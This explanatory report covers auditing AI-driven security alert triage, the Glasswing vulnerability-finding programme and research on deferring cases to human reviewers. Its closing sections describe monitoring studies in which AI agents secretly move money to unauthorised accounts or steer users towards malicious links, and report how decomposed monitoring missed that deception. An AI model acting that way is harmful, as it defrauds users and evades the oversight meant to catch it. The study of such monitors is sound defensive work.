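Lawyers have more experience than security teams with this kind of audit. In a large American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case, and software often ranks millions of emails and files so that lawyers read only the ones most likely to be relevant. Before they stop reviewing, lawyers commonly run an elusion test, in which they draw a random sample of the documents the software set aside and count how many are relevant.

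The best-known pitfall of sampling discarded documents also applies to a SOC: a low rate of relevant documents in the discard pile can follow either a thorough search or a poor one, depending on how many there were to find. Suppose the software sets aside a million documents, and a sample of 2,000 contains ten relevant ones. That is a rate of 0.5%, or about 5,000 relevant documents in the whole pile. If the lawyers have already found 45,000, their recall is about 90%, but if they have found only 5,000, it is about 50%.

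A 2018 court order in a price-fixing case against American chicken producers combined several of the precautions described above. It required an expert to review 3,000 documents: 2,000 from those the software had excluded, 500 from those reviewers had marked relevant and 500 from those they had marked irrelevant. The expert was not to know which group each document came from.

The method works better for lawsuits than for security. Relevant documents are usually far more common in the pile than attacks are among closed alerts, so a few thousand checks give a useful estimate. Courts also ask for a reasonable search and accept that it will miss some documents, whereas one missed intrusion can be a disaster.

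### Glasswing: checking every finding

In its own search for software flaws, Anthropic aims to have people check everything a model flags. Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, so that they can search their own software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. For each finding from these scans, an outside security firm, or occasionally Anthropic, is meant to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report for the project's maintainers.

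By late May, the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, found that 90.6% were valid, and agreed that 62.4% were of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

That estimate assumes that the unreviewed findings are as good as the reviewed ones. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, objected that the findings sent for review were probably not a random sample. If the most convincing findings were sent first, the rate among the rest would be lower.

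The backlog has grown since May, when outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities and about 21,100 remained. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 out of 37,966, which left about 31,600. The firms reviewed some 27 candidates a day over that period, so clearing the backlog at the same pace would take more than three years even if the models found nothing new. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who sign up for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Those maintainers now check the reports themselves.

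Repairs are slower still. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 of them and released fixes for 629.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, alongside 1,654 marked as duplicates and 419 withdrawn. VulnCheck questions how the share of valid findings could have risen to 94.2% with so many duplicates and withdrawals. It also notes that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports from OSS Scanner as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine.

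Some of this criticism rests on a misreading. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the 217 are only part of the 629 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard, and that VulnCheck itself sells vulnerability data. Duplicates are also compatible with a high rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so it can still be real. Duplicates do mean that there are fewer distinct flaws than findings.

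The curl result is harder to dismiss. It is consistent with the 94.2%, which covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed and uses their broader definition of a valid bug. But it is a reason not to apply the 94.2% to unreviewed reports or treat it as the share that maintainers will find useful.

The model's severity ratings have been less reliable than its findings. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers scored, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Help Net Security describes one case in which the model rated a flaw in the program Temporal Server as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Since Anthropic prioritises findings of high and critical severity, inflated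 ratings use up scarce review time on minor flaws.

Reviewing a random sample of 400 of the 31,600 unreviewed findings would settle much of the dispute about validity, because it would show what share are valid to within about five percentage points. The firms could review that many in about two weeks at their pace since May. Precision is easier to estimate than the rate of missed threats in the alert queue, because valid findings are common among those the model flags, whereas missed threats made up only 0.05% of the closed alerts.

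### Flaws that the model never flagged

Reviewing all 37,966 findings would measure the model's precision but not how many flaws it missed, because reviewers would see only what the model flagged. A project with no findings might be secure, or the model might have missed every flaw in it.

Auditing for overlooked flaws is also harder than auditing closed alerts. An analyst can judge each alert separately, but code that the model did not flag doesn't divide into separate cases. An expert could spend weeks on one component without being sure that it had no flaws.

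Testing a model on known flaws partly solves this problem, as planted cases do for auditors. Anthropic cites CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, on which the best results rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. These results measure recall, but only for the kinds of flaw in the test.

People can also estimate the model's recall from flaws that others find independently. If outside researchers discover 50 flaws in a project that the model has already scanned, and 40 of them are on the model's list, its recall is about 80%. A SOC can do the same with intrusions it learns about in other ways, such as from the police or a customer, by checking whether the model had closed the related alerts. This method requires no random sampling, but it is likely to overestimate the model's recall. If people and the model tend to overlook the same flaws, the hardest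 ones are on neither list, and the estimate leaves them out.

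## How does a system learn which cases to pass to a person?

Confidence routing sends people the cases where the model's confidence is low. It is easy to set up because it needs only the model's own scores, but it assumes that a person will do better wherever the model is unsure. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should keep these cases despite its low confidence. With illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should hand over more cases than its confidence alone would suggest.

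Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, in which the system also learns from the person's record. They prove that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty to every case the model declines, is the special case where the person is equally reliable on every case. A SOC that uses a single confidence threshold in effect assumes that its analysts are as good at handling malware as stolen passwords.

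### The ideal rule

If only accuracy matters, the system should pass a case to an analyst when

A(x) − k > M(x)

Here x is everything the system knows about the case, A(x) is the analyst's chance of being right on cases like it, and M(x) is the model's. The smallest gain in accuracy that would justify the analyst's time on one check is k. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this rule makes the fewest errors when k is zero, and their framework can also include a penalty for asking the analyst.

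Suppose a well-calibrated model is 80% sure that each of two alerts is harmless. The first comes from a tunnel on a student's laptop, a kind of alert that analysts on this network know well. The second comes from a scrambled script that they find hard to read, running on a server.

| | Student's tunnel | Scrambled script |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of being right | 80% | 80% |
| Analyst's chance of being right | 95% | 70% |
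| Analyst's chance less 5 points for time | 90% | 65% |
| Ideal rule | Pass to the analyst | Leave with the model |

A confidence threshold can't separate these two kinds of alert. With 100 alerts of each kind, a threshold of 75% sends none to the analysts, and the model gets 160 right. A threshold of 90% sends all 200 to the analysts, who get 165 right. The ideal rule sends only the 100 tunnel alerts to the analysts, which gets 175 right in total with half the human work of the 90% threshold.

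When some errors do more harm than others, the rule should compare expected harm instead of accuracy. The model called the laptop alert harmless with 97% confidence. An analyst with the average error rates from the earlier queue would be right about such an alert 92% of the time, so a rule based on accuracy would leave it with the model. But if the team considers a missed attack as bad as 100 false alarms, the expected harm of closing the alert equals 3 false alarms, because there is a 3% chance of an attack. Passing it to the analyst lowers that to about 0.7, so the check is worthwhile unless the analyst's time is worth more than 2.3 false alarms.

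### Training the rule

Nobody knows A(x) and M(x) in advance, so the system has to learn them from past cases. The natural aim is to minimise the team's total errors, counting the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's on the cases it passes on. This count is hard to minimise directly because training works by making many small adjustments, and most of them don't change the count, so there is no way to tell which direction would reduce it.

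Mozannar and Sontag replace the count with a smooth formula. They treat "pass to a person" as one more answer the model can give, so an alert model has three outputs: threat, harmless and pass. The model turns its scores for these into shares, written s, that add up to 1, and acts on the largest. For each past alert, the training loss is

L = −log s(correct answer) − [analyst was right] × log s(pass)

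The bracket is 1 if the analyst's recorded answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the analyst was wrong, the second term disappears, and training pushes the model towards the correct answer and away from passing. If the analyst was right, training also rewards passing, and the loss on that alert is lowest when the correct answer and passing have equal shares.

The balance over many similar alerts decides what the model does. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the shares settle at

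s(answer) = P(answer) / (1 + A)

s(pass) = A / (1 + A)

where P(answer) is the true probability of that answer. "Pass" therefore has the largest share exactly when the analyst's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the likeliest answer, which is the ideal rule with k at zero. For the student's tunnel, the shares are 41% for harmless, 10% for threat and 49% for pass. For the scrambled script, they are 47%, 12% and 41%, so the model answers "harmless" itself.

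A simpler method is to train one model to give answers and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compare the two models' confidence. With unlimited data and flexible models, this also leads to the ideal rule. Joint training helps when data or model size is limited, because the model can concentrate on the cases it will keep. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five kinds and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and comparing confidence reached 62.3%. With all 50,000 pictures, joint training's advantage, averaged across a range of simulated experts, was about one percentage point.

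Specialising may also leave a SOC's model bad at handling the alerts it has learned to pass to analysts, which is a problem on a night when no analyst is available.

### When the model cannot be retrained

Most security teams buy their model or rent access to it, so they can't change how it answers. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) points out that retraining large modern models can be prohibitively expensive even for those who could do it. Two-stage deferral leaves the model as it is and trains only the rule that decides which cases go to the model and which go to a person.

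Madras and colleagues describe a basic version with two thresholds on the model's existing score. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and passes everything in between to a person. The team chooses the thresholds that give the best results for the person and model together, so the person's record influences where they are set. But two alerts with the same score get the same treatment, so this version can't distinguish the tunnel from the script.

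A separate router that also looks at the alert itself can tell them apart. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, treat the finished model as one expert among several, and train a router to choose between them. With one model and one analyst, the loss for each past alert is

L = −[model was right] × log s(model) − [analyst was right] × log s(analyst)

The costs can include the price of asking each expert as well as their errors.

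If the analyst and the model were both right on an alert, the two terms push the router equally in opposite directions, and if both were wrong, both terms are zero. The router therefore learns which to prefer only from alerts where exactly one of them was right. For the earlier pair with 90% and 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.5, that is 140 alerts in 1,000, and the analyst was right in only 20 of them.

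The router can learn which kinds of alert the analyst handles better than the model, but it can't detect when the model is wrong about a particular alert. If it could, a job with two possible answers wouldn't need the analyst, because the router could reverse the model's wrong answers. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router's estimates have to be accurate for groups of cases narrow enough to show where the analyst or the model is stronger. Routing to an expert analyst is therefore harder than routing to a novice, because the expert's accuracy varies in finer ways.

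A badly fitted router can undo the benefits of a good model and analyst. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* proposes letting the router return both the model and the analyst when the data don't show which is more likely to be right. A team could give such alerts to both, if it has time.

### Limited analyst time

The ideal rule weighs the analyst's time in each decision but doesn't limit how much of it the system uses in total. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) derives the best rule for a fixed budget. The system ranks cases by how much the person is expected to improve the result, then passes them on from the top until it reaches the budget or the expected improvement falls to zero.

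Suppose analysts can take 800 alerts a day. They are 15 percentage points more likely than the model to be right on 500 of the day's alerts, and 5 points more likely on another 1,000. The best plan is to pass them the whole first group and 300 alerts from the second, which adds about 90 right answers. If analysts were better only on the first 500, passing on any more would lower accuracy, and the team could spend the remaining time on audits.

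This budget is a share of all cases, so it doesn't limit the number passed on in a particular hour. A rule that passes on 3% of alerts sends analysts 12 in an hour with 400 alerts and 60 in an hour with 2,000, and an attack is likely to cause the busier hour. Researchers have planned around the queue itself since at least 2019, when a proposed method chose alerts in two steps under a limit on analysts' capacity. Ndichu and colleagues list this method among those tested only in simulation.

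Pugnana and colleagues also question whether the person should take over the whole case. In their invented example, a case has four possible answers. The model's evidence narrows them to two, and the person's narrows them to a different two. Each is right half the time, and so is any rule that chooses between them. If the person gives the missing fact to a model that can use both sets of evidence, the model is always right. In a SOC, this might mean asking an analyst whether an employee is travelling rather than whether the alert is a threat. The same budget rule applies, with cases ranked by how much the extra fact is expected to help.

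### The missing human answers

To train a deferral rule, a team needs past alerts, each with the information the system would have had, the correct answer, and the answer an analyst gave without AI help. The model's answers are easy to add, since the team can run it on old alerts overnight, as long as those alerts weren't in its training data. Analysts' answers are harder to get. Many old alerts were never investigated. Where analysts worked with an AI assistant, the records show what they decided after seeing its verdict, which may differ from what they would have decided alone. Once the model starts closing alerts, analysts review those alerts only in audits.

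Using closed tickets as a record of the truth makes this worse. If the only evidence that an alert was harmless is that an analyst closed it as harmless, the analyst is right by definition. The bracket in the training loss is then always 1, so the system learns to treat analysts as always right and pass them every case, unless the loss includes a penalty for using their time.

A team needs about 60 answers to estimate an analyst's accuracy on one kind of alert to within ten percentage points, if the true figure is 80%. For 50 kinds of alert, that is about 3,000 answers, which would take one analyst three months at ten minutes each. Measuring what share of real threats the analyst catches takes 60 real threats of each kind, and most SOCs will never have seen that many.

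Researchers have proposed several ways to train a system with less data from each person. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, since their mistakes tend to follow common patterns, but the resulting rule fits an average analyst rather than the one on duty. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) describes a way to choose cases so that as few answers as possible are needed to find where a person makes mistakes. For SOCs, Ndichu and colleagues cite a 2022 method that asks analysts about the alerts most critical to a decision. In a simulation, it made each label about three times as useful. DeSalvo and colleagues ask at most one expert about each training case, and ask more often when the routing rules still under consideration disagree. Their method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries, but it requires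 the correct answer for every case.

When human answers are missing, Mozannar and Sontag predict whether the person would have been right. The rule requires only this, and it is easier to predict than the answer itself. They had human answers for 5,000 photographs but not for another 50,000, so they trained a model on the 5,000 to predict human errors and used its predictions for the rest. The answers came from real crowdworkers, whose accuracy was about 95.2%. The combined system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for the method that compares confidence. But it also sent 48% of the photographs to people, compared with 21% for the other method, so part of its advantage may come from using people more.

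### CSIRO's system that learns on the job

A deferral rule trained once on old alerts can't learn from the answers analysts give afterwards. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that keeps updating its rule.

First, four conventional classifiers rate each alert as critical, high, medium, low or normal. If the alert matches one that an analyst has already rated, the system reuses the analyst's rating. The remaining alerts go to a second program, the deferral agent, which either accepts the classifiers' rating or passes the alert to an analyst. The agent learns by reinforcement, trying out decisions and receiving points for the results. It gets no points for accepting a rating and loses 5 points for sending an alert to an analyst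 when the classifiers had rated it correctly. If they had rated it wrongly, sending it to an analyst earns 9 points if the alert was really critical, 7 if high, 5 if medium, 3 if low and 1 if normal.

These points determine when an alert is worth an analyst's time. Leaving aside effects on later decisions, the agent gains by passing a critical alert to an analyst if the chance of a wrong rating is above 36%, and a normal one if it is above 83%. But the points depend only on whether the classifiers disagreed with the analyst, so they don't account for the analyst's mistakes. The agent therefore learns where the classifiers are weak, but not where people are better.

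Jalalvand and colleagues simulated the analyst, always using the correct rating from the dataset as the analyst's answer. They explain that this kind of training needs hundreds or thousands of answers, and that weeks of experiments would disrupt a real SOC. Their test used around 28,000 answers and covered 12 weeks, with about 400 alerts an hour. The single analyst had 48 minutes of each hour for alerts and needed from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. They compared the system with the classifiers alone and with confidence routing, which passed an alert to the analyst when fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

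On the first of two public collections of network traffic, UNSW-NB15, the system correctly rated 97.7% of the critical alerts it handled, compared with 86.4% for confidence routing and 84.1% for the classifiers alone. The classifiers had already separated all threats from normal traffic, so the improvement was in judging how severe each threat was. Over the 12 weeks, the system cut the number of alerts it passed to the analyst from 16 an hour to 10. But confidence routing passed on far fewer, because the classifiers usually agreed even when they were wrong. With an analyst who never makes mistakes, passing on more alerts can only help, so a fair test would have given both methods the same amount of the analyst's time.

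The results on the second collection, CICIDS2017, look better than they are. Jalalvand and colleagues report that the system rated 100% of critical alerts correctly, compared with 62.4% for the classifiers alone. However, the 100% covers only the 348 critical alerts, out of 553, that the agent reached before the analyst's time ran out. The system starts with the alerts that the classifiers rated most severe. The classifiers had rated about 345 critical alerts correctly, almost exactly the number the agent reached. In the published comparison, they had labelled all the other critical alerts "normal", which put those alerts at the bottom of the list. The agent therefore probably reached the critical alerts that already had the right rating and never got to the others. If so, the share of all critical alerts with the right rating hardly changed.

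A real deployment would also have to deal with analysts' errors. The system stores every analyst rating and reuses it for matching alerts, with no way to revise it, so one wrong rating could make the system repeatedly close alerts about the same kind of attack. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having several analysts review an alert before the system stores the rating, or auditing the stored ratings regularly.

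### Two thresholds with an error limit

A team may care more about limiting how many attacks the model closes than about finding the best division of work. *Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (July 2026) describes a way to set that limit without retraining the model. The system closes alerts with low threat scores, escalates those with high scores, and passes the rest to an analyst. The team chooses two limits, one on the share of threats the system closes and one on the share of harmless alerts it escalates. In the queue of 10,000 alerts, limits of 1% would allow the system, on average, to close one of the 100 threats and escalate 99 of the 9,900 harmless alerts.

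The method sets its thresholds by conformal prediction, a technique that turns a model's past scores into a limit on future errors. To set the closing threshold, the team collects n past threats that played no part in training the model, and ranks them by score. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, write out the rule for a similar system. For a limit of β, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

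k = β(n + 1), rounded down

and the system may close only alerts that score below it. With 199 past threats and a limit of 1%, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the next threat is the same sort as the 199 before it, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which has a probability of 2 in 200, or 1%. The guarantee holds however bad the model is. A bad model gives many threats low scores, which lowers the threshold, so the system closes fewer alerts and analysts get more. The same argument applies to the escalation threshold, with harmless alerts in place of threats and high scores in place of low ones.

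The data can't support the limit if the team has too few past threats. With only 50, k rounds down to zero and no score is low enough for closing to meet the limit, so the July method switches off automatic closing and leaves those alerts to people. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 known threats, and a limit of 0.1% requires 999. To find 99, the team would have to determine the truth about roughly 10,000 alerts if 1% of them are threats, or about a million if 0.01% are.

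In a simulated SOC with both limits set at 1%, the method handled 73.7% of decisions automatically. It stayed close to the limits, closing 1.01% of threats and escalating 0.99% of harmless alerts. In a second test, the researchers ran four classifiers trained on CICIDS2017 on a different collection of network traffic, and some did far worse. After the researchers reset the thresholds with labelled examples from the new traffic, the share passed to analysts rose to between 79% and 99% for the worst-affected classifiers. The method had responded to lower accuracy by automating less, which a team would notice at once. But someone first had to label the new examples, and few SOCs could staff a queue that large.

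### What the limit doesn't cover

The limit applies only to the automatic decisions, not to the analysts' mistakes. In the simulated SOC, analysts were left with the hardest 26% of alerts, about half of which were threats. If they missed a fifth of those threats, they would miss about 26 for every 1,000 alerts in the whole queue, while the system could wrongly close at most about 10. Because the thresholds depend only on the model's score, the method, like confidence routing, passes on alerts that are hard for the model, whether or not they are easier for analysts.

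The 1% is also an average over the possible sets of past threats, so the share for any one team can be higher. With 199 past threats, there is a 9% chance that the true share of threats closed is above 2%. Collecting more past threats narrows the range of likely shares.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that future threats will resemble past ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. It can fail even if attackers change nothing, because a SOC's known threats include only those somebody noticed. Attacks that look harmless are more likely to have been missed, so they are under-represented in the data the team uses to set the closing threshold, and the system may close more attacks than the limit allows.

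New kinds of attack break the assumption. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested this on web traffic by leaving one family of attack at a time out of the data used to train the models and set the thresholds. They set the limit on closed attacks at 5%. For families included in that data, most models stayed within the limit, and the highest rate among the main models was 5.9%. ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers had trained to detect attacks, closed 1.2% of the known attacks but 65% of path traversal attacks, which make a web server return private files, when that family was left out. Jev, a commercial model that they used without further training, closed no more than 2.5% of any left-out family, although its makers may have trained it on these publicly known attacks.

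A team can run the same test before it trusts a limit, by leaving one known kind of attack out of the training data and counting how many of those attacks the system closes. Kisielewicz and colleagues advise repeating the test over several training runs. When they trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data, the share of held-out path traversal attacks that it rated less than 5% likely to be attacks ranged from 37% to 60%.

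## Does passing uncertain cases to people raise accuracy in practice?

Researchers usually test deferral with simulated people, as CSIRO did. The main tests with real people come from outside security. A Google DeepMind team gave a fact-checking model's least confident answers to people, which raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. A later study of the same approach on a wider range of questions found a gain of 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

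One formula helps to explain the difference. When people answer some cases and the model answers the rest,

change in accuracy = share of cases passed on × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

Confidence routing therefore works only if low confidence picks out cases that people judge better than the model does.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested confidence routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated every sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as correct.

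The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out the badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. The model's confidence was the share of those remaining runs that agreed with the majority, so it ranged from 50% to 100%. When confidence was 62% or lower, people's answer replaced the model's.

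The people were 475 online workers, screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. A single worker was right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority of its raters was right more often:

| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82% |
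| Confidence routing | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92% |

The last column follows from the other two. On the low-confidence sentences, the model's accuracy fell by about 32 points and the raters' by only 11, which left the raters 10.8 points more accurate than the model. These sentences made up 14.6% of the total, so passing them to the raters raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 30 more right answers.

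Routing helped because human review can raise accuracy more easily on sentences the model often gets wrong. For review to break even across all 1,918 sentences, people would have to be about seven times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. On the 280 routed to them, the break-even ratio is only about 1.5, because the model does little better than a coin toss there. In a second round of the experiment, single raters working without AI help corrected 61.5% of the model's errors on these 280 sentences and got 28.7% of its right answers wrong, a ratio of 2.1. That ratio was high enough to raise accuracy on the 280 but would have lowered it across all the sentences.

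Routing could not correct about 125 of the model's roughly 236 errors, because they were in sentences the model was confident about. People gave about 1,540 ratings to the 280 sentences, which is roughly 60 hours of work at their average pace, or two hours for each additional right answer. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The exact threshold wasn't critical, though, since routing with a range of thresholds below 74% was also more accurate than the model alone.

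### What to show the person

An analyst who receives an uncertain alert could see everything the model found and concluded, or only the alert. Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of this choice in their second round, with a separate group of about 72 raters for each. One group worked without help and nine saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. These are some of the results for single raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

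| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

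(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts followed them too readily. They did much better than unaided raters when the model was right and much worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Only quotations without a verdict clearly improved accuracy when the model was right without lowering it when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that the evidence may still be useful when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

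Raters in the two-argument version saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, each with its own evidence. They didn't over-rely on the model, but they didn't benefit from it either, and may have ignored it. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate between models.

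Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't solve the problem of over-reliance. Some raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong from about 61% to 67%. But raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still followed its wrong answers, whether or not they were offered the bonus.

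The study's highest accuracy, 91.3%, came from combining confidence routing with the quotations. To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers opened this version to everyone who had taken part before. The majority was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 71.3% in the first round. However, many of these raters had more practice than those in the first round, so the quotations may not account for all of the two-point gain in overall accuracy. The second-round groups are a fairer comparison. There, the quotations raised single raters' accuracy by six points on 14.6% of the sentences, which adds about 0.9 points overall.

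A third round supports this doubt. By then, single raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing the low-confidence sentences to a majority vote of these practised raters gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with the quotations, so the quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing the full output, including the verdict and the model's confidence, now lowered single raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

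Practice also raised accuracy at least as much as voting. Routing cases to one practised rater gave 89.7% accuracy, slightly more than the 89.3% from a majority vote of about five beginners. That's encouraging for a SOC, which can rarely have five people judge the same alert.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested confidence routing on a much wider range of work. The paper used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering web research, long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The routing test excluded one source because the model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, got 98.3% of its questions right. It used 40% of the remaining questions to set the thresholds and the other 952 to measure the results.

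GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of these questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of three online workers. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of four questions. Three of the four came from a set that people could answer by searching the web, and one came from graduate-level science. The study was far too small to rule out chance as the explanation for such a gain.

Routing could add little accuracy because the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect choice between them would have reached only about 78%. The rules achieved very little of this gain because the model's confidence didn't show where people were better. On the least confident answers from each source, 122 of them in the test set, GPT-5-mini was right 37.7% of the time and the workers' majority answer was right 35.2% of the time. At DeepMind, the sentences on which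 the model had low confidence were hard for it but easier for people, while here the low-confidence questions were hard for both.

On the conversations involving possible deception, the model's confidence didn't help identify its wrong answers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence only about half the time. The worst case was SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent does an ordinary office job and may also be carrying out a secret harmful task. GPT-5-mini was right on 59% of these but remained highly confident. Recalibrating the confidence scores doesn't make them any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

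The researchers also tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence questions. The first was to show them the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Single workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came from questions the model had got right:

| | Workers without help | Workers shown two answers |
|---|---|---|
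| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. People who adopt the model's right answers become more accurate, but they add nothing to a system that already has those answers. Routing with this help reached the same 69.3% accuracy as routing without it. Offering a second answer didn't make people much more critical. They tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, and when the model was wrong, they adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

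### Splitting a question into parts

In the other form of help, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. People had to answer only the smaller questions on which the model's confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

The method worked best for questions that need several separate facts, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events. On 20 web-research questions, it got 55% right, compared with 45% for unaided workers and 30% for the model alone. It also did much better than unaided workers on long stories, but people contributed little to that result, since the model passed them only 0.5% of the parts and the method only matched the model's own accuracy. On graduate-level science, where the parts of a problem depend on each other, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Each of these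 figures comes from 20 questions or fewer.

The split-up method got none of 17 low-confidence conversations right in a test of detecting deception, where people had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model alone got 14 right, and the majority answer from unaided workers was right in nine.

The problem was in the parts, which in both conversations below left out whether the assistant was acting deceptively. In one, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In the other, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 confidently, so it passed none to the person.

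Security investigations could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an intruder disguises stolen files as a nightly backup. A model might generate questions about whether the backup started on time, whether it finished and whether the account had permission. The answers could all be reassuring but miss the important question of why the backup is going to a server nobody has used before. A team that splits investigations into parts should always also give the analyst the original alert and the overall question.

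Shi and colleagues later tried an improved version that kept each part tied to the overall question. With help from Gemini 3 Flash, the workers' majority answer was right on 71.7% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts, compared with about 61% without help. This version avoided the earlier complete failure, but Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so people still weren't adding to the model's accuracy. On another set of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying missing ones.

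### Sending each kind of case to whoever handles it better

The type of case might show where people are better, even if confidence doesn't. In the conversations from the nine-source study, people were good at noticing manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing technical threats, such as suspicious links. In the office transcripts, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, while the model caught harmful steps hidden in routine work, such as payments of the wrong amount.

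Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions for a language model, which read each question and decided whether a person or an AI should answer it. On eight new sets of safety-related questions, accuracy averaged about one point lower than the AI's alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Routing raised accuracy by about five points on detecting lies and lowered it by about seven on questions about different cultures. A SOC should therefore be wary of general claims about what people are good at, and base its rules on how its own analysts have done on its own alerts.

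They also tried confidence routing with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right on 67.0% of 3,163 test questions, compared with 64.6% for the majority of three unaided workers. A simple rule compared the consistency of the model's five answers with that of the three workers' ratings and followed the more consistent side. It reached 67.9%. The gain was larger than chance would explain, but picking the correct side whenever either was right would have reached 79.1%. Routing had no dependable advantage on individual tasks. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, it averaged 0.3 points below whichever side was better on that task.

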